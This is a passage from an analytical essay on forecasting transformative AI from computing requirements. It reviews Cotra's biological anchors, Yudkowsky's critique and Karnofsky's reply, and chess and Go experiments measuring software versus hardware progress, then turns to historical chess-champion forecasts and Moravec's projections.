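|---|---|
| One second | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
| One hour | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| One year | 2 × 10³⁸ |

Cotra thought models with short horizons could do a lot of customer service, routine programming and factory work. A transformative model might need a long horizon because it would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Existing methods learned far less efficiently. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, had trained on the equivalent of 7,000 years of play. The human ability to learn quickly evolved through selection over animals' whole lifetimes, so training a model with that ability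 might also require feedback over months or years.

There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward actions likely to pay off later. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's Dota program played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasted about 20, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

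The report adds estimates based on the computation in a human lifetime, on the size of the genome and on all of evolution. According to Epoch AI, these and the brain-based estimates together received 90 per cent of the weight, and the remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that all of them were far too low. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* puts the resulting forecast at a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2052.

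Barnett and Besiroglu objected that the estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude and offer few predictions that anyone can test along the way. Cotra does predict that training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person should take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at an estimated cost of $200 million. Training GPT-4 later took about that much compute, but the model was trained mainly to predict the next token, so it does not test a prediction about training with feedback after an hour of play.

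### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. His central premise is that the computing power needed for a task depends on how much the builders know. The brain therefore shows only how much evolution needed with its own methods. Engineers will use different methods, and no one knows how much computing power those will require at each level of knowledge.

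Yudkowsky also argues that brains and computers use computation too differently for a comparison to be useful. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. Yudkowsky sees no better reason to compare their operations than to compare their power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI becomes possible once a computer can draw 20 watts.

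Another premise is that methods not yet known will determine how much compute is needed. Cotra allowed for better software by halving the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that new methods do not reduce the requirement at a steady rate. Applied to the past, Cotra's rule implies that someone using the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power.

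The Go results support him here. At AlphaGo's gain of 56 points per doubling of hardware, the older program Crazy Stone would have needed 17 doublings, or about 150,000 times as much hardware, to make up its 961-point deficit. Crazy Stone might have improved at a different rate, but 16 times as much hardware would almost certainly not have been enough.

Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that the estimate was even an upper bound. It is one only if a network built to Cotra's specification would work, and he suspected that models like GPT-3 would not get much better than GPT-3, however large they became.

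### Replies to the critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable, and that most of these objections are aimed at a claim it does not make. Finding a cheaper route first would lower the requirement, so the estimate is a rough upper limit. Karnofsky had made the same case in an earlier essay, whose title describes the method as being for "bounding, not pinpointing". This answers the premise about unknown methods, but the estimate is still of little use to someone who wants to know how far below the limit the real requirement lies.

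Karnofsky replied to the comparison with watts by arguing that computation has a better record. AI performance had risen steadily with it, and programs had begun to succeed at vision and speech as their computing power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He also expected engineers to use computation about as well as evolution had. This last claim is a judgement, and it is where the two sides really differ. One reader replied that human research and evolution explore possible designs in such different ways that the computation one needs may be a poor guide to how much the other needs.

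Another reader objected that suitable data and training environments might run short before computing power did. A third replied that a company spending $10 billion on computing could spend a tenth of that to hire 2,000 professionals to produce them for five years, at $100,000 a year each. The objector thought this would work for tasks like translation, but that data for harder tasks was hard to create at any price.

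Karnofsky accepted that an upper limit depends on networks close to existing ones continuing to improve. He considered this assumption "tentative and probably true", while Yudkowsky had called it tentative and probably false. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that the scaling laws had mostly held and that the field had not shifted to a new kind of method by February 2026. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive sooner than the 2050s has held up better than his reason for doubting the upper limit.

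### Comparison with current models

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, and quotes an estimate that training compute grows fourfold each year. If that growth has continued since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the leading models of November 2026 took about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Their developers do not publish the real figures. Z.ai did publish enough to calculate GLM-5's. It trained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens, with 40 billion parameters active for each, so the main training took

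6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 28.5 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| System or estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Perfect Hex on a 9-by-9 board | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Chess network at grandmaster blitz strength, one pass through the data | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GLM-5, 2026 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Leading models, November 2026, if growth continued | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Cotra, human lifetime | 10²⁸ |
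| Cotra, brain-sized network with a one-second horizon | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Direct approach, constants refitted in 2024 | 3 × 10³² |
| Direct approach, original constants | 10³⁵ |
| Cotra, brain-sized network with a one-year horizon | 2 × 10³⁸ |

The leading models already match skilled people on METR's coding tasks. Their training used about 2,000 times less compute than the lowest estimate for a brain-sized model, and perhaps 30 million times less than the original direct approach estimated. Both methods therefore gave correct but very loose upper bounds for those tasks. The closest estimate in the table is based on a human lifetime, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 5 per cent.

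The comparison is not a fair test of the estimates for transformative AI, which is a much higher standard. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Cotra's figures also assume the methods of 2020. If better methods have cut the compute needed threefold each year, as Forethought reports, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020, or about a third of the one-second estimate.

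With its original constants and a slowdown of 53, the direct approach also predicts that a human expert should be able to identify text from existing models trained on 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after about 1,500 tokens, or two to three pages. Yet such models can complete half of a set of software tasks that take people up to 27 hours. This ability comes partly from imitation and partly from training on problems with checkable answers, and the formula for the loss does not include the latter.

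Alexander concludes that METR's results rule out the one-second horizon, since models can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and are not yet transformative. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the time before feedback during training. Models that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time now complete tasks that take people many hours, which is better evidence for Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer ones.

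Alexander reports that by 2022 Cotra's central forecast had moved from the 2050s to 2040. He attributes most of the original error to the assumed rate of software progress rather than to the biological figures. In early 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, wrote that forecasts made that January about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

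## Measuring the requirement again with later software

Cotra had to assume a rate of software progress. In chess, researchers can measure that rate directly by running a newer program on less and less hardware until it plays only as well as an older machine did. This also gives a new estimate of the computing power needed to match a champion.

### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

In 2019, hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran such a test with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. The aim was to measure a "hardware overhang", which exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written good enough software. hippke published the test in August 2020 and summarised it in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021).

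Stockfish played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against several older programs with known ratings. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could search in a game. Speed tests of chess programs on old machines let hippke convert each limit into MIPS, and the MIPS into an approximate year.

On a 2019 desktop, at about 100,000 MIPS, Stockfish had a rating of around 3400. Its rating fell below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS and below Kasparov's 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. With 2016 software, an ordinary desktop could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

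Moravec put Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, so the requirement fell about 44,000-fold between Deep Blue and Stockfish. The test's summary gives a reduction of only 100- to 1,000-fold because it compares desktop programs with one another. Desktop programs did not reach Kasparov's level on the computers of the time until about 2005. If they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as Stockfish, they ran at 6,800 to 68,000 MIPS, which was already 40 to 400 times less than Deep Blue.

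Some of the 44,000-fold saving was available in 1997. Deep Blue didn't use null-move pruning, and its 480 chips did only as much useful work as 40 to 60 chips. Much of the rest probably comes from searching unpromising moves less deeply. A 12-ply search examines about 2.2 billion positions (6¹²) if each ply multiplies the work by six, but only 4,096 (2¹²) if each ply doubles it. The smaller search overlooks more, but the difference shows how much work a program can save by ignoring bad moves.

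### What happens to Moravec's check

By Moravec's calculation, Kasparov's brain was 1/30 as efficient at chess as at the tasks it evolved for. With 68 MIPS in place of Deep Blue's 3 million, the same calculation gives

68 / 100,000,000 = 6.8 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one part in 1.5 million. Kasparov's brain was the same in both cases, so the fraction mostly measures how good the chess program is.

If the efficiency stayed at 1/30 instead, a whole brain would be equivalent to 30 × 68, or about 2,000 MIPS. Moravec estimated a single retina at 1,000 MIPS, so the brain would do only as much computing as two retinas.

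### How reliable is the figure of 68 MIPS?

The test's stated error in its computing estimates, about 20 per cent and certainly less than 50 per cent, is too low. Stockfish never ran on a 486, and the conversion to MIPS assumes that an old processor does as much chess work per instruction as a new one. In benchmarks hippke later cited, a modern AMD processor searched 47 positions a second for each MIPS, but a 150 MHz Pentium searched only 20. Allowing for that difference would raise the requirement from 68 to 160 MIPS.

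The 2021 follow-up avoided this conversion by counting positions. It started from a public list that rated Stockfish 8 at 3302 on an Athlon processor, with 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds a move. At 777,000 positions a second, this is about 17.5 million positions per move. Stockfish then played a series of matches against itself, in which one side had half the other's time:

| Positions per move | Rating | Points lost by halving |
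|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,093,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The losses vary irregularly because the matches were short, with 100 games each at first and up to 1,000 later. Interpolating between the rows puts Kasparov's level at about 83,000 positions per move. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes, over 400,000 times as many, though Stockfish may do a different amount of work on each position.

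According to the follow-up, the hardware for Kasparov's level became available in 1997 rather than 1994, but its own numbers suggest a date before 1997. Searching 83,000 positions in 22.5 seconds takes 3,700 positions a second, and the follow-up lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200. But these benchmarks are inconsistent too, since the 150 MHz Pentium above reached only 5,626. The follow-up warns that the speeds it assigns to past years may be wrong by a factor of a few.

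At 20 positions a second per MIPS, searching 3,700 positions a second takes about 180 MIPS. With three minutes per move, a program could search the same 83,000 positions at about 23 MIPS. If 1997 is the right date, a 300 MHz desktop of that year would have had about 560 MIPS, assuming it executed as many instructions per cycle as the 150 MHz Pentium. Even then, the requirement would have fallen more than 5,000-fold since Deep Blue.

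The rating scale adds another error. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. If the public list's ratings were 200 points too high by human standards, matching Kasparov would take about 340,000 positions per move, four times as many as without that correction.

Self-play probably causes an error in the opposite direction. In hippke (2021), *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish are 631 points apart in the developers' own tests but only 379 on a list that includes other programs. If self-play exaggerated the effect of slower hardware by the same ratio, Stockfish would lose strength more slowly than the table shows, and about 23,000 positions per move would be enough.

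### Memory and tuning

The original test also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory. A 486 could in principle use that much, but hardly any had it. This may matter little for playing strength, because hippke found reports that resizing Stockfish's table of stored positions changed its strength by only a few points. The slowness of old memory is a greater concern and could explain part of the lower number of positions per MIPS.

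A more fundamental problem is that developing Stockfish took a lot of computing power, because developers learn which changes help by having their programs play enormous numbers of games. Paul Christiano raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, where he offered prizes of up to $10,000 for better measurements. He wanted to exclude knowledge that had taken more computation than people could afford in the old program's time, or at least to measure its effect.

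Stockfish's developers usually test changes in games lasting about 30 seconds. Suppose testing one change takes 10,000 such games, or 83 hours on one modern processor core. A 1995 Pentium, at roughly 1/240 of the speed, would need more than two years to play the same games. A 1994 desktop might have been fast enough to run Stockfish 8, but it would have been too slow for developing the program.

### Machines that beat strong humans with less hardware

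Matches against people also support a large fall in the requirement, and they don't rely on a chain of self-play. In 2003 Deep Junior drew a six-game match with Kasparov. Regan rates its moves at 2855 ± 275, almost the same as Deep Blue's 2850 ± 190. Deep Junior's computer had a peak speed of about 15 billion instructions a second (15,000 MIPS), which is 1/200 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. That speed is also within the range of 6,800 to 68,000 MIPS implied for the desktop programs of that period.

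An earlier comparison of the two machines mistakenly put Deep Junior at 0.15 trillion instructions a second instead of 0.015 trillion. Since it put Deep Blue at 1.5 trillion, the error made Deep Junior appear to use a tenth of Deep Blue's computing power rather than a hundredth.

Six years later, the program Pocket Fritz 4 played in the Mercosur Cup in Buenos Aires, running on a mobile phone. It scored 9.5 out of 10, including a win over a grandmaster rated 2522. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) puts its performance rating at 2938, though ChessBase sold the program and so had an interest in the result. Regan rates its moves at 2905 ± 165.

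The performance rating is imprecise because such ratings change very quickly near a perfect score. If Pocket Fritz had lost one of the games it won, it would have scored 8.5 and its rating would have dropped by about 210 points. Its opponents were also much weaker than Kasparov, with an average rating of about 2430. Regan's rating is better evidence that the phone played at a champion's level, but his range extends down to 2740. ChessBase does not give the program's search speed, so the result does not provide a figure in positions per second.

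In *Komodo 8* (2014), Albert Silver, an editor at ChessBase, tested the effect of software by giving an older chess program a large hardware advantage. He had heard a grandmaster and another strong player say that chess programs had improved over ten years only because computers were faster. He ran Komodo 8, a leading program of 2014, on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, on a desktop. The desktop was about 50 times faster, based on how long Komodo took to reach 20 ply on each device.

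Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Each program had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move, and they played each of three openings twice, swapping colours for the second game. Six games are too few to measure the size of Komodo's lead, but even a tie would have meant that eight years of software improvements offset a 50-fold difference in speed.

Several readers objected to the match conditions. One thought the phone was only eight to ten times slower than the desktop, but another had measured a factor of 41 on similar devices. Others doubted that a program written in 2006 could make full use of a 2014 processor. If it couldn't, Shredder's advantage could have been smaller, since Silver had timed Komodo rather than Shredder on the desktop.

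### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, the number of positions a strong program needs to evaluate has also fallen. AlphaGo evaluated about 60,000 positions a second in 2015, or 300,000 per move in DeepMind's rating tests, which allowed five seconds a move. That version was not yet as strong as the best humans. KataGo later became superhuman with about 64 visits per move, about 4,700 times fewer. The saving in computation also depends on the size of the networks. If KataGo's network needed ten times as much computation per position as AlphaGo's, KataGo would still use about 470 times less computation per move.

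KataGo plays well even without looking ahead. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* reported that it reached 5 dan, an advanced amateur rank, on the Online Go Server using one processor core and one playout per move. The commenter also said that programs from before neural networks could not reach that rank even on large clusters.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) lists AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5135, compared with 3800 for the leading human player, Shin Jinseo. The hardware on which AlphaGo Zero reached that rating is therefore only an upper bound on what it would need to match him.

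The commenter argued that most of the improvement in Go came from hardware that made it practical to train large networks, because the basic search methods were much older. Later programs do need less compute to run, but training them took a lot of compute. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training reduced the compute needed during play about fifteenfold. A program that runs on one processor core may therefore have been impossible to produce when such processors first appeared.

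### Old programs on new hardware

Running an old program on a new computer shows how much of the improvement can come from hardware alone. For this comparison, hippke used Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to equal the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast. That speedup closed 189 rating points of the gap between the two versions, which is half the gap on the independent list and 30 per cent of the gap in the developers' tests.

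Better software improved play as much as five doublings of computing power would have, while faster hardware provided three doublings. Software improvements therefore halved the computing power required about every 19 months. The games lasted no more than 30 seconds, so the result may differ at tournament speed.

A longer comparison used Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s. It was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern server, searching about 200 times as many positions per move, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and won none. This gives it a rating of 2689, 941 points below Stockfish's 3630.

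The hardware had added 274 points to Rebel's rating. The whole gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on the new one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounts for 23 per cent and software for 77 per cent.

These shares depend on which program is used to measure the gain from the faster computer. In the table for Stockfish 8, reducing the search from 17.5 million positions by the same factor of 200 lowers its rating by about 440 points. If Stockfish 13 behaved the same way, hardware would account for 36 per cent of the gap. Stockfish gains more than Rebel from a fast computer, and this extra gain comes from the software and hardware together.

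### Estimates from the historical record

Historical ratings cover more programs, but hardware and software usually improved together. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three. The data were noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress in both games. For chess, half is about 25 points a year, or 50 points per doubling if hardware speed doubles every two years.

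One of Grace's examples shows how easily gains from hardware and software can be confused. The top rating on a Swedish list of chess programs jumped sharply in 2008, when the list moved to faster computers. The new program Rybka 3 appeared on the list at the same time, and other lists also showed a jump although their hardware had not changed. The average program gained 120 points from the new computers, so the rest of the increase in the top rating probably came from Rybka 3.

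An estimate can also easily attribute all the progress to hardware. Levy and Newborn supported the value of 200 points per ply by noting that the best programs gained 200 points for each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objects that this leaves almost no room for better software. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) contains a similar calculation, in which nine doublings since Kasparov's defeat, at 50 points each, add 450 points, roughly enough to reach the level of the programs of 2014. Regan acknowledges that much of the gain came from better algorithms and puts the current gain at nearer 30 points per doubling.

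Thompson and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of computing power on programs' ratings. In 31 observations of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. In 104 observations for Go, the gain was 246 points, but computing power explained only 49 per cent of the variation.

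Newer programs had both faster computers and better software, and a regression on computing power alone attributes to hardware any software gains that came at the same time. The figure of 88 per cent therefore does not mean that hardware caused 88 per cent of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues base their claim that more computing power improves performance on engineering experiments. Such experiments can show that hardware matters without showing how much of the historical gain it caused.

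The Rebel test provides a check on the regression, which predicts that 200 times as much computing power should add about 560 points, at 242 points for each factor of ten. The increase added 274 points to Rebel's rating, and reducing computing power by the same factor lowers Stockfish 8's rating by about 440. The regression therefore appears to overstate how much more computing power improves a fixed program. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite the finding that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop, which is hard to reconcile with a 12 per cent share for everything other than computing power.

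They also estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, whereas the operations of AlphaGo's value network suggest a factor of about 20. They count every processor in AlphaGo as 16 processors, each 100 times better than Deep Blue's, and add together hardware from different versions of AlphaGo. They acknowledge that the exact number of processors is unknown.

### Software gains depend on the size of the computer

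Christiano suggested two tests to separate better software from software that is better adapted to bigger computers. In the first, the old program plays on its original hardware, and the tester measures how little computing power the new program needs to match it. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computing power the old program needs to match it. If the new software were more efficient by a fixed factor, both tests would give the same ratio.

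The published results allow a rough version of this comparison. Rebel searched about 90,000 positions per move on its original Pentium to reach a rating of 2415. Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with about 16,000, a reduction of less than sixfold. When Rebel searched 16 million positions per move on a modern computer, Stockfish 13 matched it with 20,000, a reduction of 800-fold. The two results come from different versions of Stockfish and different rating lists, but these differences are unlikely to explain why the second reduction is more than a hundred times the first.

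This is probably because better pruning saves more work in a deeper search. If one program's work grows sixfold with each extra ply and another's grows threefold, the second does 1/16 of the work at four ply and 1/4,096 at twelve. Rebel's programmer also had no reason to prepare it for searches of 16 million positions.

Whether a neural network is more efficient than a conventional program also depends on the computer. Leela Chess Zero can beat conventional programs on modern hardware with graphics processors, but in hippke's original test it needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium.

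Estimates of the rate of software progress in chess therefore vary widely:

| Comparison | Approximate interval | Fall in computing power needed | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue to Deep Junior | 6 years | 200-fold | 9 months |
| Deep Blue to Stockfish 8 | 19 years | 44,000-fold | 15 months |
| Shredder 10 to Komodo 8 | 8 years | more than 50-fold | under 17 months |
| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 8 years | 32-fold | 19 months |
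| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, at 16 million positions for Rebel | 25 years | 800-fold | 31 months |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 8, at Rebel's original speed | 20 years | 6-fold | 8 years |

The comparisons with Deep Blue give the fastest rates partly because Deep Blue used its hardware inefficiently. The slowest rate measures improvement at a level of play that no leading developer is still trying to reach. A past rate used to estimate a future requirement should come from a similar level of performance and a similar amount of computing power. Even between the two Rebel comparisons, the time the requirement takes to halve differs by a factor of three.

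## Turning a computing requirement into a date

An estimator who knows how fast computing power is growing can turn a computing requirement into a date. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(required / available),

and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait.

Effective computing power grows as computing gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, and better software needs less of it. The yearly growth factors from these three sources multiply. *AI Economy Timelines*, a personal forecasting project, finds that spending on training a model has grown 4.89-fold a year. The cost per FLOP has fallen by 24 per cent a year, so the same money buys 1.32 times as much computing each year. Multiplying the two gives 6.4-fold growth a year, close to the 5.97-fold growth the project finds in training compute.

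Forecasters often account for software progress by multiplying training compute by the factor that better methods save. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the result effective compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

### The 1970s chess estimate as a date

The highest 1970s estimate for chess was that a program had to run about 4,000 times faster to match the world champion. That is 12 doublings (2¹² = 4,096), which take 18 years if speed doubles every 18 months and 24 years if it doubles every 24 months. Counting from 1975, a program would match the champion between 1993 and 1999, and Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997. The lowest estimate, 256 times faster, is eight doublings and gives a date between 1987 and 1991.

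The assumed doubling time was about right for chess machines. Moravec reports that the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-million-fold in 40 years. That is 23 doublings, or one every 21 months. At that rate, 12 doublings would end in 1996.

The requirement was less accurate. Allowing for the smaller gain per ply at higher ratings raises it to between 9,000 and 900,000 times and moves the date to 1995–2015. The calculation also left out improvements in software. If software had halved the requirement every 19 months, as it did between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the original 4,000-fold gap would have closed between 1984 and 1986. The estimate of 1993 to 1999 was good partly because the first error made it too early and the second made it too late.

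### What a hundredfold error costs

If the true requirement is 100 times the estimate, the wait grows by 6.6 doublings. For the chess estimate, this would move the date from 1993–1999 to 2003–2012. The same error costs far less time when growth is fast:

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, at the recent rate | 1.32 times | 17 |
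| Speed, doubling every 24 months | 1.41 times | 13 |
| Speed, doubling every 18 months | 1.59 times | 10 |
| Speed, doubling every 12 months | 2 times | 7 |
| Training compute, including higher spending | 5.97 times | 2.6 |
| Effective training compute | 10 times | 2 |

When computing power grows quickly, even a very uncertain requirement can give a useful estimate of the date. Cotra's estimates for a one-second and a one-year horizon differ by a factor of about 30 million. Computing power would take seven and a half years to grow by that factor if it increased tenfold a year, and 50 years if it doubled every two years.

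The fastest growth in computing power depends on spending, which cannot keep rising at this rate for long. At 4.89 times a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to $100 billion in less than three years. If spending then levelled off, cheaper hardware and a threefold yearly gain from software would still provide a 100-fold increase in effective computing power in a little over three years. If software progress stopped too, the same increase would take 17 years. Underestimating the computing requirement therefore causes the largest error in the date when the true requirement would be met only after spending levels off.

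### Forecasts of a chess champion

In 1957 Herbert Simon made the best-known early forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. He and Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the text, which cites recent developments and the speed of research, not a computing requirement. Moravec says computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war. At that rate they would have become only 32 times faster in ten years, and nearly all the remaining improvement would have had to come from better programs.

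In 1968, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, lost a friendly game to David Levy, the international master who later beat Cray Blitz. McCarthy made a similar forecast, predicting that a program would beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, that McCarthy was wrong, and the AI researcher Donald Michie took half the bet. The stake later more than doubled as others joined in, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. Levy won by beating Chess 4.7 in 1978, and he won a second, five-year bet in 1984. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989, 21 years after McCarthy's prediction.

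Levy's own forecasts were not always so good. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he once wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction and that no program was likely to become an international master before 2000. By 1979 he was sure that a computer would eventually be world champion.

Computer History Museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 conference panel that could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. In January 1988, a reporter asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied, "No way," according to Scientific American (1990). The computer Deep Thought defeated one ten months later.

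In 1986, the year he published *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy extended a graph of programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985. The line reached world champion level in 1994. Three years later, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton gave their own dates. Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a newsgroup discussion, report both forecasts from a book by Levy and Newborn. The table compares them with Deep Blue's win in 1997:

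| Forecast | Made in | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| Levy's graph | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Survey, approximate median | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Hsu's answer | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman's answer | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt's answer | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
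| Levy's answer | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| David Cahlander's answer | 1989 | never | – |

The median summarizes the group better than the mean, because the mean leaves out anyone who answered "never" and a few very late dates can pull it up. The median was as accurate as Levy's graph, with each off by three years. The graph implied a wait of eight years when the real one was 11, and the median implied 11 when the real one was eight.

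Individual opinions were much less reliable than either. Levy's answer in 1989 was 20 years later than the date implied by his graph, which was far more accurate. But one successful extrapolation doesn't show that extrapolations are generally better than experts. Hsu gave one of the most accurate answers, but he was also building the machine, and a year later he hoped to win as soon as 1992.

Hyatt's forecast became less accurate as he studied the problem. In the 1993 discussion he moved his date from 2000 to 2010–2020, because programs could not judge whether an isolated passed pawn was a strength or a weakness. Such a pawn has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns able to stop it, and programs could not search nearly deep enough to settle the question. He thought that programs already searched well enough and mainly needed more knowledge. Programs did have this weakness, but Deep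 Blue could win a match without solving every such problem.

### When was the forecast fulfilled?

The survey asked when a program would "defeat the human World Champion", without saying whether that meant a single game or a match. One contributor to the 1993 discussion guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Deep Blue did win its first game against Kasparov in 1996, but it won a match in 1997, 23 years earlier than the contributor guessed. Another contributor thought a match would never happen, because no champion would agree to play a machine that was obviously getting stronger.

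After Deep Blue's win, Levy (1997) compared two decades of forecasts with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly improvement in playing strength. He concluded that Deep Blue belonged to the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, which is a more cautious verdict than the match result suggests. If the forecast meant a machine clearly stronger than the champion, the right date may be a few years after 1997, which would make the survey's median more accurate and Levy's graph less accurate.

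Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, applied a still stricter standard to Simon's forecast. He doubted that Deep Blue, which its builders had designed specifically to beat Kasparov, would have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship.

### Moravec's $1,000 machine

Moravec made the same kind of conversion for the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. By 1998 he had raised the requirement tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, but still expected home computers to reach it before 2030. He could keep the date because he thought growth in computing power had sped up, from a doubling every two years after World War II to every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

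He estimated that individual AI programs could use about 500 MIPS in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 17.6 doublings, which would end in 2016 if each took 12 months, 2024 if each took 18 months, or 2033 if each took 24 months. His forecast therefore didn't require doublings every 12 months to continue.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of his requirement, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He chose a $1,000 machine because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to do the work of one person when people were much cheaper. The choice of price affects the predicted date as much as the estimate of the brain does. The two prices differ by a factor of 20,000, or about 14.3 doublings in computing power per dollar, which take about 14 years at one doubling a year and 29 years at one every two years.

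The price of arithmetic has fallen about as Moravec expected. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars), has a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Drexler's figure of $150,000 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2017 gives a similar result. If the cost fell by 24 per cent a year, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would cost about $1,300 in 2026. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, Moravec's requirement has become affordable on schedule, at least for work that a graphics card can divide into many parallel calculations.

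Moravec expected computer memory to grow as fast as speed, but it has grown more slowly. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes he estimated for the brain.

Moravec's economic argument also needs revising. At $3 an hour for an H100, renting even Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs less than a professional's time. But developers built capable systems before machines were cheap. They train a model on a huge computer, then spread the cost by running copies of it for many users. Moravec himself described this arrangement, with factory supercomputers training programs for robots that had a thousandth of their power. His $1,000 machine therefore indicates when people can afford to run such a system, but the computing needed to train it can become affordable at a different time.

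### Does performance follow hardware?

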